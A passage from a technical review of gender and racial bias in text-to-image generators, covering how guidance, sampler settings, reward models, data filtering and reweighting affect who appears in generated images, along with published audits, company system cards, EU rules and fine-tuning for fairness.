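Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison for a newer open model. The nearest equivalent is *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), which used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor, to generate 10,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a person". Men appeared in 65% of them, and in half of a sample of 88,714 images from LAION-5B. The researchers conclude that the training data can't fully explain SDXL's biases.

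AlDahoul and colleagues did not match the captions in their sample to the prompt, a weakness shared with the first comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also assume that SDXL was trained on LAION-5B. Their figures for race show the opposite pattern, with White people in 63% of the sampled training images and 47% of the generated ones.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures instead of training data. Across 20 occupations, men made up 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Men's share also varied across five differently worded prompts, with a standard deviation that averaged 9.6 points for version 1.5 and 13.3 for 3 Medium. With only 20 pictures per prompt, chance alone would give about 10 points for an occupation whose pictures are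 70% men, so chance probably explains much of the variation, though not the increase.

Gupta and Brown's gender labels also conflict with those in the earlier study. They report that at least 76% of version 1.5's teachers were men, while Seshadri and colleagues found that between 58% and 87% of the same model's teachers were women, depending on the prompt. The prompts were similar, so the difference more likely comes from the labelling. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which labelled many more faces male than FairFace did in the audit of LAION-5B, and they set it to label pictures even where it detected no face. One of them checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels, but that is a small sample for 20 occupations and four models.

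Outside researchers can repeat the matched comparison only if they can search a model's training captions. According to *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained it on filtered parts of LAION-5B, so the comparison could work for that model. They have not disclosed the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

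## Amplification added after training: sampler settings and scoring models

The network in a diffusion model only estimates which part of a noisy picture is noise. A separate program, the sampler, uses these estimates to remove the noise over a set number of steps. Whoever runs the generator chooses the number of steps, whether the sampler adds fresh noise between them, and how strongly it follows the prompt. These choices don't alter the trained network, but they can change how many women appear in pictures of lawyers.

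### Why guidance exaggerates

Almost all text-to-image generators use classifier-free guidance to follow the prompt more closely. At every step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(x, c) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 there is no guidance, and the pictures are often incoherent and match the prompt poorly. An idealised sampler would produce each picture with a probability proportional to

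p(x | c)^(1 + w) / p(x)^w

where p(x | c) is the picture's probability given the prompt and p(x) is its probability without one. Suppose that 70% of a model's lawyers are men, that men are half of all the people it draws, that the pictures differ only in gender, and that w is 2. The share of men among the lawyers becomes

(0.7³ / 0.5²) / (0.7³ / 0.5² + 0.3³ / 0.5²) = 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

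At the default setting of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which corresponds to a w of 6.5, the same formula gives 99.8%.

The result also depends on how common men are in the model's pictures generally. These examples all use a w of 2:

| Men among lawyers, no guidance (%) | Men among all people (%) | Men among lawyers, with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 93 |
| 70 | 80 | 44 |
| 50 | 40 | 69 |

Guidance strengthens whatever distinguishes lawyers from people in general, which may not be the majority gender. In the second row, men are less common among lawyers than among people overall, so guidance reduces the share of men among lawyers.

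Real samplers only approximate this formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, can both miss the idealised distribution. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step, while DDIM in its usual form does not. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance but can differ with it, because the formula applies to finished pictures and the sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. In one example that the paper solves exactly, the output variance is 1 without guidance. Guidance with a w of 2 should reduce it to 0.5, but DDPM reduces it to 0.39 and DDIM to 0.25.

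The more recent *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the pictures for a prompt as several clusters around a common centre. Guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each cluster and, up to a limit, concentrates the outputs around the picture that the sampler would reach from a starting noise of exactly zero. The researchers observed both effects in large image generators. The 93% figure therefore helps explain why guidance can exaggerate a majority, but it doesn't predict what a particular generator will do.

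### Guidance in recent generators

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect of guidance for 33 occupations at five scales. Their guidance scale equals 1 + w, so a scale of 1 means no guidance. In FLUX.2, an open generator from 2025, the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between scales of 1 and 5. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that researchers had debiased at a scale of 7.5 also drifted at other scales, by 13.2 and 19.3 points.

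The shift favoured men. Kim and colleagues compared the lowest and highest guidance scales for 25 occupations with US workforce figures, using four prompts per occupation. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

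The third row of the table above suggests why. If a model draws mostly women when it has no prompt, guidance moves an evenly split occupation towards men. Guidance left the gender ratio unchanged when it was about 63% women in FLUX.2 and about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3. Shifting the empty prompt towards "male" moved these points to 50% and 52%, which is good evidence that the empty prompt was responsible. A general push towards men could also contribute to the excess of men that Contreras found in every category of occupation.

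### Steps and added noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Nathan Roos and colleagues kept trained models fixed and varied the sampler. They measured the share of generated pictures that follow the majority pairing in the training data, such as a particular digit on a red background.

The first experiment used models trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The majority pairing of digit and colour was less common in the outputs than in the training data when guidance was low and steps were few, but more common when guidance was strong. The same trained model could therefore weaken or amplify the correlation, depending on the sampler settings.

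Guidance didn't amplify every colour. With ten colours and strong guidance, the model exaggerated saturated colours such as red and green but stopped producing the grey that belonged to the digit 9. Roos and colleagues think this happened because guidance pushes colours away from the average, which is grey. They used only red and green for their main guidance test.

More steps also strengthened the correlation in the digit models, but only when the sampler added fresh noise. Adding more noise strengthened it too, but only in the middle of the process, around the point where the background colour became recognisable. The researchers had expected noise to weaken the correlation, because they thought random deviations would produce more of the rare pairings.

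Roos and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 sampling steps. As the number of steps rose, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Each sample had at least 673 usable pictures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The picture quality score levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising. The result shows that the number of steps changes the bias, but it doesn't show whether the model amplifies bias from its training data, because the researchers had no matching figure for lawyers in that data.

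They offer two explanations. With few steps, each step is large and inaccurate. This may push the picture away from the usual result early on, and later steps then turn it into a good picture of a rarer kind. Fresh noise may also move a half-finished picture from a path leading to a rare pairing onto one leading to a common pairing. They assume this is more likely than the reverse.

The second explanation can't account for the lawyer result, because the sampler in that test added no noise. It is also incomplete for the digit result, because a perfect sampler without guidance gives the same distribution with or without fresh noise. Each rare picture may be more likely to switch, but there are so many more common pictures that equal numbers switch each way. Some error in the network's estimates or the sampler's steps must upset that balance.

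### How biased was the face dataset?

Roos and colleagues found similar patterns in a model trained on BFFHQ, a collection of face pictures in which most young people are women and most old people are men. They say 95% of the pictures fit this description, but give the figure as 99.5% for some results, including those on guidance.

Both versions of the dataset exist. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) used one in which 0.5% of the pictures go against the pattern, which gives 0.995. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) lists several versions, including one with 17,100 pictures that follow the pattern and 900 that don't, which gives 0.95. Roos and colleagues may have used both, or one of the figures may be a mistake.

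The difference matters because a model that follows the pattern in 97% of its outputs amplifies a bias of 0.95 but weakens one of 0.995. At 0.995, amplification also can't exceed half a percentage point. The face results support the finding that sampler settings change the bias, but the size of any amplification is uncertain.

One digit result has a similar problem. Changing only the number of steps moved the share from 0.46 to 0.74, which the researchers describe as a change from weakening to amplification. But they also give the training share for that test as 0.995, which would make even 0.74 a large reduction.

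### Auditing many guidance scales

Checking a generator at every guidance scale takes a lot of computing. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace most of the image generation with a small model that tracks a single number. Their method works as follows for each prompt:

1. Run Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1,000 random starting points at each of six guidance scales between 0 and 9.
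2. Turn the unfinished picture at each of the 50 steps into an image, and use CLIP to score how masculine the person looks, from 0 to 1.
3. Train a small network on 800 of the starting points to predict how this score changes from step to step at a given scale.
4. For a new scale, simulate only the scores, from the first step to the last.

Simulating one sample takes 0.259 seconds, compared with 5.035 seconds for generating and scoring a picture. However, the training data for each prompt requires 6,000 full runs, which take about 8.4 hours at 5.035 seconds each. Generating and scoring 1,000 pictures at each of eight scales would take 11.2 hours. Simulating them would take 35 minutes, but collecting the training data would bring the total to 9 hours, plus the time for training and for scoring the unfinished pictures. The method therefore saves much more time when an auditor wants many scales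 or very large samples.

Rahman and colleagues tested three prompts at eight scales that they had not used in training. They checked whether the difference between the simulated scores and scores from real pictures was within the range expected between two random samples of the real scores. The difference was within this range in 18 of the 24 cases. The method failed for the librarian prompt at scales of 2, 6 and 12, and for the scientist prompt at 6, 15 and 20. Half of these failures were at scales within the range used in training, so extrapolation can't explain them all.

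Passing this test doesn't always mean the error is small. The lawyer prompt passed at a scale of 2 with an average distance of 0.056 between the two sets of scores. But the librarian prompt failed at a scale of 12 with a distance of 0.014, because its real scores varied much less. The largest distance was 0.093, for the scientist prompt at a scale of 20. The audit allowed the average score to differ from 0.5 by up to 0.10, so an error of 0.093 could change the verdict. The audit's confidence intervals account for chance variation among the simulated samples but not for errors in the simulation.

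The verdicts for the lawyer and the librarian are still fairly safe. The largest gap from 0.5 was between 0.367 and 0.468 for the lawyer, who usually looked masculine, and at least 0.405 for the librarian, who usually looked feminine. The audit was inconclusive for the scientist, whose largest gap was between 0.068 and 0.168. The method also covers only guidance, so an auditor would need new runs to test different numbers of steps.

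### Models that score the pictures

Developers also use scoring models, usually called reward models, which rate a generated picture's quality or how well it matches the prompt. Many are trained on people's choices between pictures. Developers use the scores to filter training data, pick the best of several outputs, train generators further and compare finished generators.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) tested several scoring models on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward, both trained on human preferences, ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the text was negative, such as one describing someone as dishonest. VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text, ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower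 for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

Scores tended to be higher for men in mostly male jobs and for women in mostly female ones. However, men still scored higher in many mostly female jobs, while women did not score higher in any mostly male job. The matched pictures sometimes differed in details such as earrings or the background, so perceived race and gender may not explain every difference in score.

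Abdel Magid and colleagues then used the scores to improve pictures from three fast generators. They kept the generators' weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, and the researchers chose starting noise that initially produced a picture of a person from a particular group.

After this process, 89.2% of the people who had not looked White appeared White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who had looked White nearly always still did. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men. The researchers had to search for the starting noise, often against the generator's usual tendencies, so some pictures may have drifted back to what it normally produces. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, people who had not looked White kept their apparent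 race more often, which suggests that the scores caused much of the shift. The labels came from CLIP, which could have added errors.

PickScore, another model of human preferences, showed smaller racial differences in its rankings but had the largest effect on sexual content. In a separate test with prompts such as a woman holding a phone, raising the pictures' PickScore increased the share that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. An audit that only compared average scores between groups could miss this effect.

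Training the generator itself to raise its score can also change who appears. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further to raise its HPS score, and a smaller face generator to raise its PickScore. The faces became more attractive, according to a model trained on human labels, and noticeably younger and more female. ImageReward's shift was towards men, so the direction of the gender shift depends on the scoring model, the prompts and how developers use the score.

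The preference for attractive faces seems to start with the people who supply the training data. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. They ranked faces they found attractive higher, even among the real ones. The effect was weaker but still present when participants were asked to judge image quality instead of personal taste. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) likewise traces gender and ethnicity biases from human preference data into scoring models.

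These studies compare pictures from before and after a score is used, so they show what this stage adds but not how the result compares with the original training data. The stage is common. Mannering and colleagues report that most open generators on a leading public leaderboard have had some training on human preferences.

### Settings in an audit

An audit result applies to a model at particular settings. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with its matched training captions at a single guidance scale, so the amplification they found could be larger or smaller at another. To make the result repeatable, an auditor has to report the sampler, the number of steps, the added noise, the guidance scale and the formula that defines that scale. The formula is needed because a guidance weight of 2 in Roos and colleagues' paper is the same as a scale of 3 in Kim and colleagues' paper.

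The best settings depend on what the audit is for. Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number of sampling steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned, which would suit a study of training. An audit of what users receive should use the settings they are likely to have, including any scoring model that selects pictures before users see them. Default guidance scales differ between models, from 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 4.0 in FLUX.2. Comparing generators at their defaults therefore shows what most people will get, but not whether a difference comes from the newer model or the different setting.

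## Commercial image generators: checks by their makers and by outsiders

The company that builds an image generator can compare its training data before and after each stage of preparation, which outsiders usually can't do. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, which it released in 2022 after training it on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a safety filter that removed more pictures of women than of men, and how the company corrected the imbalance.

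### How the filter changed the data

OpenAI didn't want DALL·E 2 to learn to draw graphic violence or sex, so it trained classifiers to find such pictures and removed them from the training data. Staff started with a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category, then labelled more pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. They chose a threshold that caught nearly all the unwanted pictures along with many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model a missing subject later than to make it forget one. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't break any rule.

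To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two reasons why its filter removed images of women more often than images of men. Web pictures may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers themselves could also have been biased.

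The filters examined only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI counted how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The count took a few minutes. After filtering, "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

These figures confirm the direction of the change but don't explain its size in the CEO pictures. If 1,000 captions had contained "woman" and another 1,000 "man", the filters would have left 860 and 940, and women's share would have fallen from 50% to 47.8%. In a set of CEO pictures where 30% showed women, the same removal rates would reduce that share to 28.2%, which is far too small a change to turn a mostly male result into an almost entirely male one. The filters may have removed female CEOs at a much higher rate than women in general, or GLIDE may have amplified a modest change in its data. OpenAI didn't publish counts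 for the CEO pictures, so chance could also have played a part.

### Restoring the balance with weights

To correct the bias, OpenAI gave the pictures left after filtering different weights in training. The company explains the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting the training loss for every dog twice restores the even split.

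Real filters affect many kinds of picture, and listing them all by hand would be impractical. OpenAI instead trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal numbers from each. It then gave each picture in the filtered dataset the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one left after filtering has to count four times.

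The formula gives the same answer as the simple correction for cats and dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so a dog picture comes from the unfiltered data with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. Its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat a weight of 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. Every picture that survives the filter makes up a larger share of the filtered dataset than of the original, by the same factor, because the filtered dataset is smaller. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all these pictures the same weight, so the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad types of picture but not the filter's exact boundary.

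When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its images became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had revealed the problem. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher, though OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear which was which.

The weights reduced the change in frequency for most, but not all, of the words OpenAI checked. These words were counted in the training data, and OpenAI gives no equivalent figures for the generated images. Even a perfect correction would have left the filtered model as biased as the unfiltered one, which already generated more men than women as CEOs.

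OpenAI removed far more data in another stage of preparation, when it deleted near-duplicates to stop the model from reproducing its training pictures. These made up almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI doesn't report a word count for that stage. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions sexualised pictures of women in web data and possible biases in the filter.

### What the companies publish now

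Companies usually release a system card or model card with a new generator, a document that describes the model and some of the tests it went through. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains detailed demographic results for the image generator in GPT-4o. OpenAI gave it and the older DALL·E 3 prompts that left the person's gender and race open, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and ran each prompt 20 times. The table shows the results for pictures of individuals:

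| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 86 | 79 |
| Prompts that produced both genders (%) | 35 | 46 |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people (%) | 90 | 67 |
| Black people (%) | 0 | 19 |
| East Asian people (%) | 7 | 2 |
| Prompts that produced more than one race (%) | 52 | 85 |
| Light skin (%) | 90 | 59 |

A prompt counts as producing both genders even if 19 of its 20 pictures show men. If a generator drew women only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one woman in 20 pictures would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. A generator can therefore score high on this measure and still be very strongly skewed. GPT-4o scored 46%, so for more than half of the prompts, every picture showed the same gender.

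Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the groups. For two genders, where p is the share of men, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. A mix of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. If so, the women were concentrated in certain prompts, while many others produced almost only men. The per-prompt average is closer to a measure of stereotyping than the overall share of men is.

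OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. But the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% in pictures of individuals and from 13% to 4% in pictures of groups. Entropy can rise while a particular group's share falls, because it doesn't depend on which groups the pictures show.

The company also checked for the opposite mistake, adding variety where the prompt implies none. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", the people shown matched expectations in 97% of GPT-4o's pictures and 92% of DALL·E 3's.

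None of these figures shows whether GPT-4o amplifies bias. OpenAI compares the generator with its predecessor and, by measuring entropy, with an even split, although it says it doesn't consider any particular balance correct. It gives no demographic figures for the training data. It also doesn't list all its prompts, so outsiders can't calculate the share of men that workforce figures would predict. If most of the prompts were for builders and mechanics, the generator could produce 79% men without any exaggeration.

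OpenAI's cards for later generators contain no demographic results. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how well the company blocks forbidden pictures. For version 2.5, testers used prompts designed to produce violence, sexual content, hate and other material that breaks OpenAI's rules. Forbidden pictures got through for 1.09% of the prompts with one of the two new models and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0.

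A test like this can't detect a demographic skew, because 20 pictures of male doctors don't break any rule. OpenAI writes that it still uses classifiers to keep sexual and other harmful material out of the training data. A filter of this kind removed more images of women than of men in 2022, but the card has no comparison of the data before and after filtering.

Google's model cards give even less information about who appears in the images. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), specialist teams separate from the developers evaluated the model for "representation", but the card doesn't define the term or report a result. On its page for a newer generator, Nano Banana 2, the company summarizes its safety filtering and testing and mentions evaluations of representation, but the summary gives no results for them.

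Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) consist mainly of scores from people who compared pictures by different generators. The 2026 card lists blurry small text and confusion between left and right among the known limitations, but does not mention demographic skew. For the training data, both cards refer readers to the cards of the language models the generators are based on.

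Preference scores are a poor substitute for demographic results. Mannering and colleagues found that people prefer pictures with attractive faces, and that training a generator on such preferences can change the apparent age and gender of the people it depicts. A generator could therefore rise in preference rankings while its demographic skew got worse.

### Comparing generators with the workforce

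Outsiders can still enter prompts and count the people in the resulting images, usually comparing the counts with labour statistics. An early study by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with US workforce figures and found that the pictures exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities. Prompts for traits and everyday objects also produced stereotypes. Neither more careful prompts nor OpenAI's safeguards in DALL·E removed the problem.

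Stable Diffusion's training captions were public, so Seshadri and colleagues could investigate how much of its gender skew came from the data. Outsiders can't run such a check on the 13 generators that Contreras tested in July 2025. He used 75 prompts, each for a different job: 25 stereotypically male, 25 stereotypically female and 25 with no strong stereotype. Each generator made one picture per prompt, apart from ten refusals, for a total of 965 pictures.

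For the baseline, Contreras asked four language models to look up the share of men in each job and took the median of their answers. He then scored each generator by how far it was from an even split compared with the workforce:

score = (d_M / d_L − 1) × 100

Here d_M is the share of men in the generated pictures minus 0.5, and d_L is the share of men in the workforce minus 0.5. He calculated this separately for male and female jobs and averaged the two results.

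Runway's Gen-4 had the highest score. It drew men in 96% of the pictures for male-dominated jobs, while men hold 81.06% of those jobs, which gives a score of (0.46 / 0.3106 − 1) × 100 = 48.1%. It drew men in 4% of the pictures for female-dominated jobs, while men hold 17.03% of those jobs, which gives (−0.46 / −0.3297 − 1) × 100 = 39.5%. The average of the two scores is 43.81%. The pictures differ from the workforce by about 15 percentage points for male-dominated jobs and 13 for female-dominated jobs.

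| Generator | Men in male jobs (%) | Men in female jobs (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 43.81 |
| GPT Image 1 | 96.0 | 16.0 | 25.61 |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 100.0 | 28.0 | 13.86 |
| Titan Image Generator v2 | 75.0 | 20.0 | −14.26 |
| Nova Canvas | 64.0 | 37.5 | −58.51 |

The ranking is based on very few pictures. Gen-4 drew one man in 25 pictures for female jobs, while GPT Image 1 drew four, and this difference of three pictures accounts for the whole gap between their scores. Changing the gender in a single picture moves a score by about six points.

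The average also hides a general excess of men. FLUX1.1 [pro] drew only men for male jobs, which raised its score, but it also drew more men for female jobs than the workforce has, which lowered it. Gen-4 had the smallest share of men overall, at 46.7%, but the highest amplification score. An audit that counted only total men and women would have missed Gen-4's stereotyping almost completely.

Amazon's two generators, Nova Canvas and Titan, were the only ones that weakened the skew relative to US figures. Titan refused nine of the 25 prompts for male jobs, so its 75% figure comes from 16 pictures. For Nova Canvas, Contreras found no statistically significant difference between male and female jobs, but the observed difference was 26.5 percentage points. With about 25 pictures in each group, the significance test could easily have missed a real difference. Contreras thinks the most likely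 reason for the better results is a safeguard around the model, such as one that rewrites prompts. He can't confirm this, because his study covers only the final pictures.

He concludes that the generators as a group significantly amplified male stereotypes but not female ones. In one passage, he says the share of men in the pictures for female jobs was 5.61 points lower than in the workforce. But by his own averages it was slightly higher, and the difference could be due to chance.

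### The same comparison in Germany

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found no increase in gender bias over the German workforce in images from five generators. The study tested DALL·E 3, FLUX.1-dev, Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 151 occupations in English and German. The researchers generated 21,140 images, used the FairFace classifier to label gender and ethnicity, and compared the gender results with February 2024 figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. In technical and engineering jobs, every generator except Playground showed a weaker skew towards men than the employment figures.

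The comparison is approximate. The agency's figures cover broad sectors, which Klassert and colleagues matched to the occupations as best they could. A sector includes jobs that are not in the prompts, and the prompts weight each occupation equally, however many people work in it.

The German prompts could also have affected the result. German job titles have gender, so "Buchhalter" means a male accountant or one of unspecified gender, and "Buchhalterin" means a female accountant. One of the study's four types of German prompt used the feminine form. Klassert and colleagues left this type out of one of their bias scores, but they don't say that they did the same in the comparison with the workforce.

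Women made up 34% of the faces generated from German prompts for technical jobs. If all four prompt types supplied equal numbers of faces, and the feminine prompts produced only women, then women made up only about 12% of the faces from the other three types. The finding of no increase in bias is therefore weak evidence about what German users get when they don't specify a woman.

The prompt's language had a clearer effect on ethnicity. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of White faces rose from 68% for English prompts to 97% for German ones. With DALL·E 3, which rewrites prompts and translates them into English, the share rose only from 43% to 46%. The results of an audit in English can therefore differ greatly from what users of other languages see.

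Klassert and colleagues also asked visitors to a website to compare two generators' pictures for bias. Among the English votes, Midjourney came slightly ahead of DALL·E 3, although DALL·E 3's pictures had a more even mix of genders and ethnicities. Visitors saw at most four pictures from each generator, which is too few to judge a skew. A generator that drew men 75% of the time would still produce two men and two women in 21% of sets of four.

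### Where the skew comes from

A difference between a generator's pictures and the workforce can arise when people put pictures on the web, when a company selects its training data, or when the model learns from that data. Labour statistics can't separate these stages. In the four invented cases below, women hold 40% of the jobs in some occupation and appear in 20% of the generated pictures:

| Women in the training images (%) | Change from workforce to data | Change from data to outputs |
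|---|---|---|
| 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | −10 | −10 |
| 40 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 | −30 | +10 |

In all four cases, an audit against the workforce shows women underrepresented by 20 percentage points. But the model reproduces the skew in its training data in the first case, amplifies it in the second and third, and reduces it in the fourth.

In the third case the training data match the workforce, at 10 points below an even split, but the model's output is 30 points below, so the whole shortfall comes from the model. Changing how the model learns would help in the second and third cases but not in the first.

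There is good evidence that the web differs from the workforce before any model is trained on it. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, published in Nature in 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues analysed more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb, covering 3,495 social categories such as occupations. Gender associations were stronger in the images than in text from the same sites. Women were also more under-represented in the images than in text, public opinion or US census data.

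"Amplify" in that title means that online images are more biased than society, not that a generator's outputs are more biased than its training data. A generator that reproduced such images faithfully would exaggerate the workforce's imbalance without amplifying the bias in its data. The excess of men that Contreras found could therefore come partly or entirely from the web. Guilbeault and colleagues' figures don't measure how much, because they come from search results and film databases, which are not the training data of any of the 13 generators.

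Commercial products add safeguards between the model and the user. In GPT-4o, a chat model can refuse a request, and other software can block the prompt or the finished picture. If these safeguards stop more pictures of women than of men, users will see too few women even if the model draws them in the right proportion.

### What an auditor would need

To find the source of a skew, an auditor has to make a separate comparison for each stage:

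| Stage | Comparison | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Workforce and raw web data | Captions and a sample of images from before filtering |
| Filtering | Raw and final training data | Word counts and labelled samples from both, and any training weights |
| Training | Final training data and model outputs | Searchable training captions, and the model without prompt rewriting |
| Product | Model outputs and what users receive | The rewritten prompts and the blocked pictures |

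For the training stage, the auditor needs the captions the model learned from. Google had its Gemini models write captions for Imagen 4's training images, so matching prompts to the original alt-text would be a mistake. The auditor also needs to control the guidance scale and other sampler settings, and to have information about the text encoder's training data if the company trained the encoder separately.

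Much of this is possible without handing over the images. A company could let an auditor run searches on its own computers and take away only the counts. It could also publish word frequencies from before and after filtering, as OpenAI did for two words in 2022. That count took only a few minutes, so the effort required is a weak reason for leaving it out of a system card.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to keep a technical file on the training data, including its origin, the filtering methods and, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases. European Commission guidelines include large text-to-image models in this category. Regulators can request the file, but the public gets only a summary of the training content, and independent auditors have no general right to see more.

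This rule requires companies to document their methods but doesn't prescribe a particular test for bias. Article 10 of the Act goes further and requires companies to examine training data for possible biases and take measures against them. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose image generator is not high-risk merely because it shows too few women as engineers.

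## Debiasing text-to-image models and testing the result

A developer can reduce bias by reweighting the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, or by choosing different sampler settings. Most research on debiasing image generators starts from a trained model, usually Stable Diffusion, and changes its weights, its denoising process, the numbers that represent the prompt, or the prompt itself.

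Most of these methods aim for an even split between groups when the prompt doesn't specify one. *EquiSteer* (2026), for example, tries to make half the pictures for "a photo of a doctor" show women, while leaving "a photo of a male doctor" unchanged. This is a different goal from removing amplification. In the invented example below, women appear in 25% of the training images of an occupation and hold 15% of the actual jobs:

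| Women in the outputs (%) | Difference from training data | Difference from workforce | Difference from even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −15 | −5 | −40 |
| 15 | −10 | 0 | −35 |
| 25 | 0 | +10 | −25 |
| 50 | +25 | +35 | 0 |

If a group makes up 25% of the training images but only 10% of the model's outputs, a correction that raises its output share to 25% removes all the amplification but still fails a test for equality. Raising the share to 50% would pass that test, but the outputs would then be further from the training data than they were before the correction.

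### Fine-tuning toward a target distribution

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further until its pictures came close to a chosen distribution. For gender, each training step works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 pictures from one prompt, which asks for the face of a person in some occupation.
2. A detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is a woman's.
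3. The program assigns a gender to each picture so that the batch matches the target with as little change as possible.
4. Training pushes the pictures towards the assigned genders. It also penalises unrealistic faces and differences from what the original model draws from the same starting noise.

If a batch shows 20 men and 4 women, a fixed half-and-half rule would turn the eight most feminine-looking men into women. Shen and colleagues instead consider random sets of 24 target genders, in which the number of women varies around 12. They keep a picture's assigned gender only if it is the same in at least 80% of the sets. The method then pushes the ten most feminine-looking people, including six of the men, towards "woman" and the ten most masculine-looking towards "man". It doesn't push the four in between.

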